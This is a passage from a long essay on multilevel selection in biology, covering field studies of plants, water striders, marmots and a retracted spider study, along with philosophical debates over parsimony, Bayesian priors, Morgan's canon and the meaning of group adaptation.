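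Contextual analysis is therefore of limited use in the dispute with Williams. His argument about slow turnover concerned the extinction and founding of populations, which the method does not measure. And if all groups have the same output, no trait can spread by raising its group's output, whatever the value of β₂. A biologist who finds a group effect therefore also needs to check whether the groups differed in output.

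### Jewelweed

Stevens et al. (1995), in *Multilevel Selection in Natural Populations of Impatiens capensis*, were the first to apply contextual analysis to a natural population. They studied jewelweed, *Impatiens capensis*, a plant that produces some seeds by open pollination and others by fertilizing itself. They followed survival for two years and seed production for one. Their measurements included each plant's height and number of leaves on several dates, and the density of the plants around it, according to Goodnight (2005) in *Multilevel selection*.

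Individual and group selection both affected survival and the number of self-fertilized seeds, but in opposite directions. Only individual selection affected the number of open-pollinated seeds. Opposite effects are not surprising, because a plant that grows tall may gain light for itself and take it from its neighbours. Under soft selection, where groups have equal output, β₁ and β₂ are also equal in size and opposite in sign, so opposite signs alone do not show that some stands did better than others. But *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* reports that the group effect was stronger than the individual effect in jewelweed, which suggests that the stands differed in output.

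For years, few biologists measured group selection in wild populations. Donohue (2004) knew of only two studies of multilevel selection in natural plant populations, both of which had found group selection. She thought biologists should ask how strong group selection is compared with individual selection, rather than whether it occurs.

### Water striders

Water striders are insects that live on the surface of streams and pools. Aggressive males mate more often than milder males in the same pool, but they harass the females. For *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* (2011), Eldakar and Gallup collected striders from a creek in Pennsylvania and scored the males' aggression in the laboratory. They set up six pools, each with five males and five females, and watched them for three weeks. Three pools had mostly mild males, and the other three had more aggressive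 ones.

The females laid almost the same number of eggs in both kinds of pool, but 80% hatched in the mild pools and 57% in the aggressive ones. After allowing for initial differences between females and for the survival of the young, Eldakar and Gallup estimated that the mild pools would produce 102 adults and the aggressive pools 32. The standardized effect of a male's own aggression on his fitness was +0.393, and the effect of his pool's average aggression was −0.485. Males of intermediate aggression did best overall.

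Soft selection cannot explain this result, because the pools differed threefold in output. But the estimate of the group effect comes from only six pools, and Eldakar and Gallup chose which males went into each. In a stream, the strength of selection between groups depends on how the striders sort themselves. Eldakar, Dlugos and colleagues (2009) let striders move freely between laboratory pools and found that aggression no longer gave males an advantage in the population as a whole. Females left aggressive males and gathered around less aggressive ones, and the aggressive males only partly caught up with them. Less aggressive males can therefore end up grouped together without being kin.

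### Marmots in Colorado

The most detailed recent study is of wild yellow-bellied marmots, ground squirrels that live in colonies. Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025), in *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, used 19 years of observations in Colorado, including more than 42,000 friendly interactions such as grooming and play, to map who interacted with whom. They then compared each marmot's social position and the structure of its group with its survival and, for females, its breeding success.

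Female marmots bred more successfully if they had fewer direct partners but were only a few links away from the rest of the group. Adult females and young males were more likely to survive hibernation in groups that would not easily split into separate parts, perhaps because such groups stay warmer together. Adult females were less likely to survive it in groups where a marmot's partners also tended to be one another's partners.

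The average strength of selection was 0.76 for individual traits (standard error 0.26) and 1.03 for group traits (standard error 0.43). These estimates are too uncertain to show that group traits mattered more, but they don't support the usual expectation that group traits matter much less. Some group effects lost statistical significance when Philson and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Unmeasured differences could also produce a group effect. For example, if cohesive groups happen to have better burrows, their members may survive because of the burrows.

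Philson and colleagues think that Williams' argument about turnover does not apply to marmots. Groups re-form every year, while a marmot that reaches adulthood lives about four years on average, so groups change faster than individuals die. The point is fair for short-lived groups, but Williams was arguing about lasting local populations. Marmot groups also consist mostly of relatives, so kin selection may account for part of any evolutionary response.

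The 2026 review collected 26 contextual analyses and could extract comparable figures from 21 of them, on plants, insects, mammals and other organisms. Selection on individuals and selection on groups acted in the same direction in some studies and in opposite directions in others, and either effect could be the larger. The reviewers describe these as studies of natural populations, but one of them, by Eldakar and Gallup, used laboratory pools. Their definition of multilevel selection also covers any case in which the group's composition affects an individual's success, so it counts soft selection. The collection is good evidence that neighbours often affect fitness, but weaker evidence that groups often differ in output because of their members' traits.

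### From selection to adaptation

A contextual analysis measures selection acting during the study. That selection changes the next generation only if offspring inherit the trait, and Philson and colleagues say they have not shown an evolutionary response. Inheritance explains only about 11% of the variation in the marmots' social behaviour.

Present selection does not show why a trait first evolved. Biologists think marmots came to live in groups partly to avoid predators, which cause 98% of summer deaths. Yet Philson and colleagues found that social behaviour had no effect on summer survival at either the individual or the group level. Goodnight similarly distinguishes research that explains existing adaptations from research that follows changes as they happen. Williams' rule applies to the first kind. To meet it, a biologist would have to show that a trait exists because of what it did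 for groups in the past.

### The spider study

In *Site-specific group selection drives locally adapted group compositions* (2014), the spider biologist Jonathan Pruitt and Charles Goodnight, who had worked on the jewelweed study, said they had shown that group selection adapts the composition of groups to local conditions. They studied *Anelosimus studiosus*, a spider of the southeastern United States that builds shared webs. Some females are aggressive and others docile. According to a news story from the University of Vermont, where Goodnight worked, large colonies had a higher proportion of aggressive females than small ones where food was plentiful, and a lower proportion where it was scarce.

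Pruitt and Goodnight described assembling colonies with different proportions of the two types and placing them at the spiders' home sites or elsewhere. They reported that the proportions that helped a colony survive varied from site to site. Over two generations, surviving colonies moved towards the mixture that suited the place their spiders came from, even when that mixture was harmful where they now lived. Pruitt and Goodnight took this as evidence that past selection between colonies had produced a way of adjusting the mixture, which would be a group adaptation.

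Critics replied in *Nature* in 2015. Some objected that the study had compared adult females with grandchildren that were probably still immature and of both sexes. A spider's behaviour depends on whether it is ready to breed. They also pointed out that colonies at new sites had kept returning to their old mixture, so the experiment provided no evidence of genetic change. Selection on individuals could explain the pattern too. If each spider becomes aggressive or docile according to which would benefit it most in a colony of that size at its ancestral site, the colony will return to its old mixture without any mechanism that evolved for the colony's benefit.

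*Group selection versus group adaptation* (2015) rejected the conclusion on conceptual grounds. Even if the mixture of spiders affects a colony's success, so that colonies undergo selection, the mixture is not necessarily a group adaptation.

The data later came into question. After journals retracted two of Pruitt's other papers, scientists began checking the data in nearly 150 of Pruitt's papers, Schleunes reports in *Top Spider Biologist's Research Under Fire*. McMaster University in Canada, where Pruitt then worked, completed an investigation in 2021 and reached a settlement with Pruitt in July 2022, but had not published its findings by then. The retraction note for a 2016 paper on food shortage in spiders records that Pruitt disagreed with the decision to retract it, while several co-authors agreed.

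*Nature* retracted the 2014 paper on 23 March 2023. In a notice above its old news story, the University of Vermont links the retraction to what it calls Pruitt's academic fraud and says that Goodnight, who has since died, was not implicated. Biologists can no longer use the paper as evidence for or against group adaptation.

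## Is parsimony a reason to believe? The debate since 1984

Biologists seldom know enough about a trait's history to rule out either individual or group selection. Under Williams' lowest-level rule, they should then attribute the trait to individual selection, because that explanation is more parsimonious. Biologists raised almost no objection to this argument in 1966. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* and has returned to it several times since, asking why a more parsimonious explanation should be more likely to be true.

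### Musk oxen and a missing reason

When wolves attack, musk oxen form a circle with the adult males on the outside and the females and young inside. The males shield animals to which they are not related, so the circle looks like a group adaptation. On that view, herds that formed circles may have died out less often and founded more new herds. Sober, in *Let's razor Ockham's razor* (1990), retells Williams' alternative, in which the circle results from each ox protecting itself. An animal does best to fight a small predator and run from a large one. Wolves are small enough for a bull to face, but a cow or calf does better to run, and it runs to the middle of the herd.

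Throughout his book, Williams took traits that other biologists had explained by their benefit to the group, devised explanations by individual selection that fitted the same facts, and chose his own. If the two explanations fitted equally well, he could have suspended judgement, and Sober wanted to know what entitled him to choose instead.

Counting causes does not show that Williams' explanation is the simplest. In 2022 Sober pointed out that Williams' argument makes sense as a comparison of "individual selection alone" with "individual and group selection together". But "group selection alone" also involves only one cause, so it is just as simple. Williams could reply that individual selection acts wherever individuals differ in heritable ways that affect their success, so biologists already accept it before they look at the oxen. That is a good reply, but it is a claim about how common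 individual selection is, which would be just as relevant if simplicity did not matter.

In general, Sober thinks that parsimony supports a hypothesis only when background assumptions connect parsimony with truth, and that these assumptions differ from one subject to another. His other example in the 1990 paper is the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. Sparrows and pigeons have wings, and iguanas do not. If the common ancestor of all three had no wings, a tree that groups sparrows with pigeons requires only one change, the evolution of wings, while a tree that groups sparrows with iguanas requires at least two. Biologists usually prefer the tree with fewer changes.

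Suppose there is a 10% chance of wings appearing or disappearing along any branch. The observed pattern then has a probability of 8.1% on the one-change tree and 0.9% on the other, so the simpler tree is nine times better supported. If the chance of change is 50%, the probability is 12.5% on both trees, and the pattern doesn't favor either. If change is much more likely on some branches than on others, the less parsimonious tree can be better supported. The simpler tree is therefore the better choice only under certain assumptions about how wings evolve, which biologists can state and test.

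### Silence and denial

A biologist who finds that individual selection is enough to explain a trait can either decline to say whether group selection also acted or say that it did not. Sober calls these policies the razor of silence and the razor of denial, and compares them to agnosticism and atheism. Steel's *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's 2015 book of the same name, describes how Sober uses the distinction to sort parsimony arguments from Aristotle onward. John Stuart Mill, for example, wrote in 1865 that there is no point in explaining an event by two facts when one suffices. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Mill's remark supports silence about the extra fact but gives no reason to think it false.

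Williams' earthworm argument also supports only silence. If nutrition fully explains the worm's gut, a biologist has no reason to add that the gut also evolved to improve the soil. The wording of the lowest-level rule fits this too, since a biologist can refrain from attributing an adaptation to a group without saying that the group has none. But Williams concluded that group adaptations hardly exist and that selection above the individual is impotent. To get from the earthworm to that conclusion, he needed either the razor of denial or independent evidence that group selection is weak.

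Sober offers a simple justification for silence, which is that a claim can never become more probable when someone adds another claim to it. Suppose a biologist is 99% sure that the worm's gut evolved for nutrition and thinks that, if it did, there is a 3% chance that soil improvement also contributed. The three things the biologist might say then have these probabilities:

| Statement about the gut | If the chance for soil is 3% | If the chance for soil is 60% |
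|---|---|---|
| It evolved for nutrition (silent about soil) | 99% | 99% |
| It evolved for nutrition and not for soil | 96% | 40% |
| It evolved for nutrition and also for soil | 3% | 59% |

Silence is the safest policy in both columns. Denial does well only in the first column, because of the 3% figure, which is not based on evidence from the worm's gut or on any rule about simplicity.

Velasco (2018), in *Ockham's Razors*, another review of the book, does not accept this justification. He says that "nutrition" and "nutrition and soil" are not rivals, because a person can believe both. And if avoiding error were all that mattered, the safest course would be to believe nothing. He adds that people often have good reason to take a side when their evidence does not discriminate. Someone who holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery has no evidence that singles it out, but should still expect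 it to lose. Velasco is equally confident that there is an ant within 100 feet of his front door, though he is in his office and has not looked.

The lottery and ant examples differ in how common winning tickets and ants are. In the same way, whether a biologist should deny that group selection shaped the worm's gut or stay silent depends on how common group selection is. One who knows that it rarely shapes traits can reasonably deny that it shaped the gut, while one who knows that it often does should at least doubt the denial.

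Velasco does defend denial in one kind of case, when a special type of entity has become superfluous. When physicists found that they could explain light without the ether, a substance once supposed to carry it, they concluded that there was no ether. Biologists did the same with vital forces, and nobody now says that we should keep an open mind about them because they might exist without explaining anything. Velasco thinks that rejecting such entities may be a basic principle of reasoning with no deeper justification.

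That principle would help Williams only if group selection were like the ether. But he accepted that it had acted on the t-alleles of house mice, and Wade later produced it in flour beetles. Saying that it also acted on musk oxen means supposing another instance of a known process. The philosopher David Lewis thought that parsimony favours theories with fewer kinds of thing, however many things of each kind there are. On his view, parsimony would hardly count against group selection in musk oxen. Sober thinks Lewis went too far, because biologists have good reason to prefer one common ancestor to two separate ones of the same kind. But that preference again rests on assumptions about how evolution works.

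### When the evidence fits both explanations

In 1990 Sober also set out the best case he could make for Williams, which he thought improved on his accounts of 1981 and 1984. He used Bayes' theorem, a result in probability theory that relates the odds on two rival hypotheses before and after new evidence:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other).

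The odds before the evidence depend on the hypotheses' prior probabilities. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A doctor deciding whether a patient with a rash has measles or mumps needs to know how often each disease causes such a rash (the likelihoods) and how common each disease is (the priors).

Suppose a biologist believes that group selection contributed to 5% of the traits found in animals of some kind, and that individual selection alone produced the other 95%. The biologist then studies a trait that benefits both its bearer and the group. If 30% of the traits produced in either way have this combination of effects, the likelihoods are equal, and the probability of group selection is still

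(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 5%.

Now suppose the trait is altruistic. Perhaps 40% of the traits that group selection helped to produce are like this, but only 1% of the others, for instance because an animal is misdirecting its parental care. The probability of group selection rises to

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 68%.

The table shows the result for different priors.

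| Prior probability of group selection | After finding a trait that benefits both | After finding a trait that costs the bearer and benefits the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 29% |
| 5% | 5% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% |

A trait that benefits both the individual and its group doesn't change any biologist's opinion about whether group selection played a part. An altruistic trait makes all of them more confident that it did, though a sceptic who initially gave group selection a 1% probability still thinks it the less probable explanation.

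On Sober's reading, Williams gave group selection a low prior because he thought natural populations rarely meet the conditions it needs to produce altruism. Groups must differ enough, and they must die out or found new groups quickly enough. Sober rejects the idea that being complicated makes group selection improbable. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is also complicated but happens constantly.

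This makes Williams' argument respectable but open to revision. Models from the decade after 1966 supported his low prior because altruism evolved in them only under narrow conditions. Wade weakened that support by criticizing the assumptions the models shared. Sober adds that the general prior stops mattering once a biologist finds that a particular species lives in suitable groups. Likewise, a doctor who learned that half the patient's class had mumps would ignore how rare the disease is nationally.

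This defence has a gap. Sober's conditions are for altruism, which selection within groups opposes, but the lowest-level rule matters most for traits that benefit both individuals and groups. Selection within groups does not oppose these traits, so slow turnover of groups is less of an obstacle. But individual selection may spread such a trait through every group so quickly that the groups soon stop differing in it. A biologist would need a separate estimate of how often group selection contributes to such traits, and Williams did not have one.

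A biologist can't get the prior from ignorance either. Suppose a biologist with no information divides the possibilities into "group selection played a part" and "it did not", and gives them equal probability. The probability that group selection played a part is then one half. But if the biologist divides them equally among "individual selection alone", "group selection alone" and "both", that probability is two thirds. Philosophers have largely abandoned the principle of treating possibilities equally when we know nothing, because it produces contradictions like this one. Sober concludes that someone who uses parsimony to set a prior must be relying on some belief about the world, even if they call the choice purely methodological.

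### When is a group term worth adding?

Sober's 2015 book gives priors a smaller role. Steel explains that Sober concentrates on two ways simplicity can matter. A simpler hypothesis may make the observations more probable, as the one-change tree does when wings rarely evolve, or a simpler model may predict new observations better.

A model with more adjustable numbers, called parameters, can always fit existing data at least as well, but it may do so by fitting accidents that will not recur. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way of estimating how well a model will predict new data. His criterion is

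AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *L* is the highest probability (or probability density) the model can give the data, and a lower score is better. One more parameter adds 2 to the score, so it is worth having only if it makes the data more than *e*, or about 2.7, times as probable.

Biologists who use contextual analysis face this choice when they decide whether to predict an individual's fitness from its own trait alone or to add a term for the average trait of its group. In an ordinary regression with *n* independent observations, Akaike's criterion favours adding the group term if the term reduces the unexplained variation by a fraction greater than 1 − *e*^(−2/*n*).

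| Number of observations | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

Suppose a model containing only each animal's own trait leaves 50 units of unexplained variation in a study of 100 animals. If adding the group term lowers this to 49.5, the fit improves by 100 × ln(50/49.5), or 1.0, which is less than the penalty of 2, so the simpler model should predict better. If adding the term lowers it to 48, the fit improves by 4.1 and the term is worth including.

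Akaike's criterion gives no advantage to lower levels of selection. A model with only a group term has as many parameters as one with only an individual term, so whichever fits better gets the better score. Sober described the same tie in words in 2022.

When a group term fails the test, a biologist has reason to leave it out and make no claim about the group's effect, but not to conclude that there is none. A group effect that explains 5% of the remaining variation would fail the test in a study of 20 animals and pass easily in a study of 1,000. The effect is equally large in both studies, but 20 animals are too few to estimate it well enough to improve predictions.

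These figures assume independent observations, which animals in the same group usually are not. Eldakar and Gallup's study included 30 male water striders but only six pools, so its sample size for estimating the effect of the pool was closer to six. Sober's defence of the criterion depends partly on its good behaviour as the amount of data grows without limit. *Sober as a Judge (2016)* questions whether that behaviour shows parsimony to be relevant to what we should believe.

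### Henderson's general account

If Sober is right, simplicity has no single justification, and Williams' argument has little in common with parsimony arguments in other sciences. The philosopher Leah Henderson disputed this in a 2017 chapter on individual and group selection. According to a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews who found the chapter convincing, Henderson argues that the better explanation is the one that needs less fine-tuning. A general theory usually has details that scientists can adjust, such as the rate of migration between groups. If the theory accounts for the evidence only when those details take special values, it explains the evidence less well.

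Henderson had developed this idea in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* with an example from astronomy. Seen from Earth, the planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards. This has to happen given the core of Copernicus' theory, in which the planets travel round the Sun at different speeds and overtake one another. Ptolemy's core theory put the Earth at the centre, and to explain the backward motion he had to add another circular motion of the right size and speed for each planet.

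The same reasoning applies to Williams' case, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose individual selection would make a certain trait common under 80% of the conditions that biologists consider plausible. Group selection would make it common only if groups differed enough, turned over fast enough and exchanged few enough migrants. If each requirement is met in one case out of five, independently of the others, all three are met in 0.8% of cases. Even a biologist who began by thinking the two theories equally probable should then favour individual selection by 100 to 1 after finding the trait. Here the rarity of suitable populations lowers the likelihood of group selection, whereas Sober put that rarity into the prior.

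Henderson (2022), in *Inference to the Best Explanation, Bayesianism and the problem of logical constraints*, also responds to Velasco's complaint that an explanation with one cause is not a rival to an explanation that adds a second. She proposes that scientists compare theories at more than one level. General theories are mutually exclusive, such as "individual selection is enough to produce traits of this kind" and "such traits need group selection as well". More specific hypotheses about a particular trait can overlap.

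Henderson's account explains why astronomers and biologists can both have good reason to prefer the simpler theory. But the size of that theory's advantage still depends on facts about populations. If each of the three conditions held in three cases out of five, all three would hold in 21.6%, and the trait would favour individual selection by less than 4 to 1. Only research on real groups can show which figure is closer to the truth, so Sober's demand that biologists state and test their assumptions still holds despite her reply.

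### Morgan's canon

Williams supported his preference for lower levels by citing a rule from animal psychology. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that researchers should not attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if one lower in the psychological scale could explain it. Morgan's dog first lifted a gate's latch with its head by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, so it could open the gate as if it understood latches.

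Many people treat Morgan's canon as a rule of parsimony, but Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that he thought the simplest-seeming explanation was often the one that credited an animal with humanlike thought. It is easier, for example, to say that a dog understood a latch than to reconstruct how it learned to open it. On another reading, the canon is a safeguard against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in animals.

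Simplicity is an uncertain guide here because researchers can measure it in different ways, so both sides of a dispute can claim the simpler theory. For example, chimpanzees competing with a human for food choose routes that the human cannot see. Sceptics say that the chimpanzees have only learned which behaviour works, so there is no need to suppose that they understand what people see. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call reply that the sceptics need a new explanation for every experiment, whereas a single ability explains them all.

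In the dispute over group selection, too, each side could claim the simpler theory. Wynne-Edwards explained territories, pecking orders, roosts and failure to breed by one mechanism, while his critics proposed a separate individual advantage for each. His theory was arguably simpler if simplicity means unifying the most facts. His critics could answer that all their explanations used one process, selection between alleles. Counting mechanisms or processes could not settle the dispute, and field biologists made progress by finding out whether birds with extra chicks left more descendants.

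Philosophers have generally thought Morgan's argument for his canon hopeless, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. They find two premises in it: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already enables an animal to do everything it does, a higher one would have brought no advantage and so should not have evolved, which is a reason to deny that the animal has it. Clatterbuck and Sober do not defend the canon itself, and the argument could fail because a higher faculty might evolve as a by-product or be useful in situations that researchers have not observed.

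Morgan's argument does not work for group selection. Faculties evolve because they are useful, so if a faculty would be useless to an animal, that is a reason to doubt that the animal has it. But group selection is a process, and it can happen even when individual selection alone would have produced the same result.

Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, in *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025), surveyed more than 200 comparative psychologists about how they understand the canon. Philosophers often describe it as a preference for explanations based on associative learning, such as connecting a sound with food, over "cognitive" ones such as reasoning. The psychologists did not generally seem to see it that way, and they still value the canon but use it flexibly. Some critics want to abandon it as an obstacle to research, but the survey suggests they may be attacking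 a stricter rule than the one many scientists follow.

### A burden of proof and its cost

The best defence of Williams' rule is that it corrects for a common mistake, which is a reason to follow it even if simplicity is not a sign of truth. When Williams wrote, many biologists explained traits by the good of the species without asking how those traits could have spread. If people tend to make mistakes in one direction, it makes sense to demand more evidence for conclusions in that direction. Morgan's canon can guard against anthropomorphism for the same reason.

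Suppose biologists study 100 traits that benefit groups, and 10 are really group adaptations. Without the rule, they accept 50 as group adaptations, including all 10 real ones, so 80% of the accepted cases are wrong. With the rule, they accept only six, of which four are real. They make far fewer false claims but miss the other six real group adaptations. If they make no claim about the 94 traits they didn't accept, somebody may find those six later. If they deny that any of the 94 is a group adaptation, they are right about 88 of them but have no reason to look for the six they missed.

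The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends simplicity in another way that fits Williams' argument. As Steel describes it, Kelly tries to show that preferring simpler theories is an efficient way to find the truth, without assuming that they are more probable. A biologist who starts with individual selection and adds group selection when evidence requires it may have to change views once. One who starts with group selection may have to change views twice, first abandoning it for lack of evidence and then bringing it back. Sober objected that Kelly's approach requires accepting or rejecting theories outright, but Steel thinks this objection is unfair because Sober's own methods also end in a choice between theories. Kelly's defence works only if the biologist keeps looking for evidence that would force a change.

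A simple explanation can also be useful because it leads to new tests. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* argues that psychologists can use ideas about simple mental processes to invent hypotheses but should not use them to choose between hypotheses. On Williams' account of the musk oxen, for example, each bull is only protecting itself, so a lone bull should also stand and face wolves, and bulls in a herd should run from a sufficiently large predator. A biologist who accepted this account because it was simpler might never test those predictions.

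The rule does the most harm when biologists stop investigating once they have a sufficient explanation at the lower level. They then collect no evidence about groups, and the shortage of known cases makes group selection seem rare. That lowers its prior probability, so the next biologist needs even stronger evidence to take it seriously. Biologists did not apply contextual analysis to a natural population until 1995. The method dates only from 1987, so Williams' rule was not the only reason for the delay, but the intellectual climate contributed. Sober recalls that Williams, Maynard Smith and Dawkins regarded group selection hypotheses as sloppy thinking as well as false.

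One remedy is for different scientists to follow different rules. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that comparative psychology benefits when researchers biased towards seeing human traits in animals compete with researchers biased against it, and each side follows its own hunches. Biologists divided in a similar way after 1966. Most looked for individual advantages, as Williams had urged, while Wade, Wilson and a few others looked for effects of groups that his rule gave them no reason to expect.

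## What makes a trait a group adaptation? The dispute since 2006

Biologists who agree that selection between groups acted on a trait can still disagree about whether the trait is a group adaptation. Since 2006 they have divided into two camps. Sober and Wilson represent one. The other includes the biologists Andy Gardner, Alan Grafen, Stuart West and Geoff Wild, who work with Hamilton's theory of help between relatives. Both camps accept that group selection occurs in nature, and both claim to follow Williams.

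Both sides can cite Williams in support because he asked for both a history of selection and good design. Sober and Wilson define an adaptation by its history. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, defines it as the appearance of design in living things, which natural selection explains. The two definitions usually cover the same traits in individual organisms but often differ for groups, because selection between groups can spread a trait through groups whose members still compete with one another.

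### The group optimum

Williams' principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, gives only a necessary condition, because selection within groups may eliminate a trait that group selection favours. To identify group adaptations, Sober and Wilson compare a trait's frequency with the frequency that group selection alone would produce, the group optimum, and the frequency that individual selection alone would produce, the individual optimum. For altruism, these are 100% altruists and 100% selfish individuals. If a population evolves to the group optimum or close to it, the result is a group adaptation. If it settles at about half altruists and half selfish individuals, the result is a compromise. Sober and Wilson leave open whether to call a compromise both kinds of adaptation or neither, and they admit that the boundary is vague. In Hamilton's wasps, selection favours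 25% sons when two mothers share a host, which is a compromise, and 45% when ten share, which is close to the individual optimum.

Group adaptations need not be altruistic. Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, illustrates this with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In one region of New Guinea, most villages have no more than 300 people, but one is five times as large because its unusual religion holds it together. Each village's religion had already spread among its members, so followers were not sacrificing themselves. Competition between villages would then favour one stable set of customs over another.

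### Groups with a single purpose

In 2009 Gardner and Grafen set a stricter standard in *Capturing the superorganism*. An organism looks designed because all its adaptations seem to serve the same purpose, as the parts of Paley's eye all serve vision. A group whose members compete has no common purpose, because some of its features help the group and others help members at the group's expense.

According to Hamilton's theory, organisms evolve as if to maximize their inclusive fitness, which is the sum of an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, itself included, each weighted by relatedness. Grafen had already derived mathematical links between this picture and changes in gene frequency. He and Gardner then asked whether biologists could treat a group as an agent trying to maximize its own reproduction. They required six links to hold:

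1. If every group does as well as possible, no gene changes in frequency.
2. If every group does as well as possible, no new gene can spread.
3. If all groups fall short equally, no gene changes in frequency.
4. If all groups fall short equally, some new gene can spread.
5. If groups differ in success, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with group success.
6. If no gene is changing in frequency and no new one could spread, every group is doing as well as possible.

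All six links hold for clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical. Four hold when competition within the group is completely repressed, so that members differ genetically but have the same expected number of offspring. None is guaranteed when members differ both genetically and in their expected number of offspring. In Okasha's example, all groups have equal output, so the third link implies that nothing should change, yet small organisms become less common.

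Repression of competition does not guarantee the fourth link, on which the sixth depends. Suppose a herd would be safer with two sentinels, but a single sentinel is useless. A rare mutant sentinel will probably be the only one in its herd, so its gene does not spread even though a better herd is possible. In a clonal herd, every member would carry the gene.

No real group is completely free of internal competition, but Gardner and Grafen reply that the theory of individual adaptation makes a similar idealization. The t-alleles of house mice spread at the expense of other genes in the same mouse, yet biologists still regard the mouse as designed for reproduction. Gardner and Grafen would therefore accept group adaptations where selection within groups has a negligible effect, a condition they think holds in some species but clearly not in most.

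They set no such condition for individuals. On their account, individual adaptations function to maximize inclusive fitness, however strong selection is within or between groups.

### Uniform groups of altruists

Wilson's altruists, who each give up 1 offspring to provide a group-mate with 5, make a good test. If half the groups contain only altruists and the other half only selfish individuals, altruists have 14 offspring each (10 − 1 + 5) and selfish individuals have 10. The altruists' share rises from 50% to 58% in one generation, and if the groups stay uniform it approaches 100%.

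Nobody in these groups does better than a group-mate by being more selfish, so there is no individual selection in Sober and Wilson's sense. They therefore call altruism a group adaptation and not an individual one. Gardner and Grafen also recognize a group adaptation if the groups are clonal, but they count altruism as an individual adaptation as well, because altruists have higher inclusive fitness than selfish individuals.

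In 2011 Sober and Wilson objected that this allows an adaptation at the individual level without selection at that level, which breaks Williams' principle. They found it ironic that they, as opponents of Williams' individualism, had to defend him against his own followers.

Contextual analysis cannot determine whether individual selection occurs in uniform groups, so Sober and Wilson added a case with mixed groups. Individuals of type E raise the fitness of everyone in their group equally, including themselves and any members of type F. Groups with more E individuals do better, but all members of the same group do equally well. Under both the Price equation and contextual analysis, this is group selection with no individual selection. Type E still spreads to the whole population, and it still counts as an individual adaptation on Gardner and Grafen's account.

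Sober and Wilson object more broadly that a label which applies to every adaptation does not explain how any of them evolved. Wilson uses the term "averaging fallacy" for treating a trait's spread through the whole population as evidence against group selection.

In *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, the philosopher Clarke offers a reading that clears Gardner and Grafen of contradiction. "Individual selection" can also mean fitness differences among all individuals in a population, regardless of their groups. Altruists with 14 offspring are then fitter than selfish individuals with 10, and Williams' principle holds. Clarke notes that Gardner and Grafen never said they were using two meanings. This reading is also open to Wilson's 1989 objection that it makes all selection individual selection, so the principle could never rule out an individual adaptation.

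Gardner and Grafen left open the possibility that their different treatment of groups and individuals would be revised. Biologists once thought that organisms maximized the number of their own offspring. When altruism seemed to refute the idea of individual adaptation, biologists were able to keep it by using inclusive fitness as the measure instead. Gardner and Grafen called for a search for a similar measure for groups, which might justify the idea of group adaptation in more cases.

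### Honeybees that eat one another's eggs

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually destroy these eggs, a behaviour biologists call policing.

Hamilton's theory offers an explanation. Suppose a queen has mated equally with ten males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her average relatedness to another worker is 0.30, and to that worker's sons it is half that, 0.15. By eating a worker's egg and leaving room for one of the queen's, she replaces a nephew with a more closely related brother. Workers may still gain by laying eggs of their own, because a worker's relatedness to her own sons would be 0.5.

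Gardner and Grafen think policing represses competition so completely that biologists can understand most colony-level traits as serving the colony's reproduction. According to Clarke, Gardner gives the example of the waggle dance, which foragers use to direct other bees to food. But Gardner and Grafen deny that policing itself is a group adaptation. A colony becomes an adapted unit only once policing is in place, so they explain policing by its benefit to the worker's inclusive fitness.

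Sober and Wilson answer that this confuses group selection with the adaptations it produces. Selection between groups can act before any group is free of conflict, and it may favour individuals that punish others even if doing so somewhat lowers their own fitness. If such punishment becomes universal or nearly so, they call it a group adaptation.

Clarke finds both accounts consistent, since they differ over how much conflict a group can contain and still have adaptations. But whether policing in bees is a group adaptation also depends on how it evolved. If policing only replaced workers' sons with queens' sons, and every colony produced as many offspring as before, all the selection would have occurred within colonies, and policing would not be a group adaptation on either account. If colonies with policing produced more offspring because their workers spent less time laying eggs, selection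 between colonies also played a part, and Sober and Wilson would have to ask which kind of selection dominated.

The table compares the two accounts on five outcomes.

| Outcome | Sober and Wilson | Gardner and Grafen |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish, despite some group selection | Individual adaptation | Individual adaptation |
| About half altruists | Compromise | Individual adaptation |
| Nearly all altruists, despite substantial selection within groups | Group adaptation | Individual adaptation |
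| All altruists, in clonal groups | Group adaptation | Both |
| Policing in honeybees | Group adaptation if group selection dominated | Individual adaptation |

In another accusation, which concerns the third case, Gardner and Grafen wrote that Sober and Wilson had made a "logical error" by thinking that selection at several levels leads to group adaptation. Sober and Wilson replied that they had said only that it sometimes does, and agreed that it would be an error to say it always does. Altruism can become nearly universal even though selection within groups opposes it.

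### Right and wrong reasons

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept the six-link method but think it lets in cases Williams would have excluded. Some aphids live in clonal groups without social behaviour. If one group does better than another because its members are better at feeding, Williams would call the group's success a fortuitous benefit. The links can still hold in such a case, but Okasha and Paternotte say they hold "for the wrong reason".

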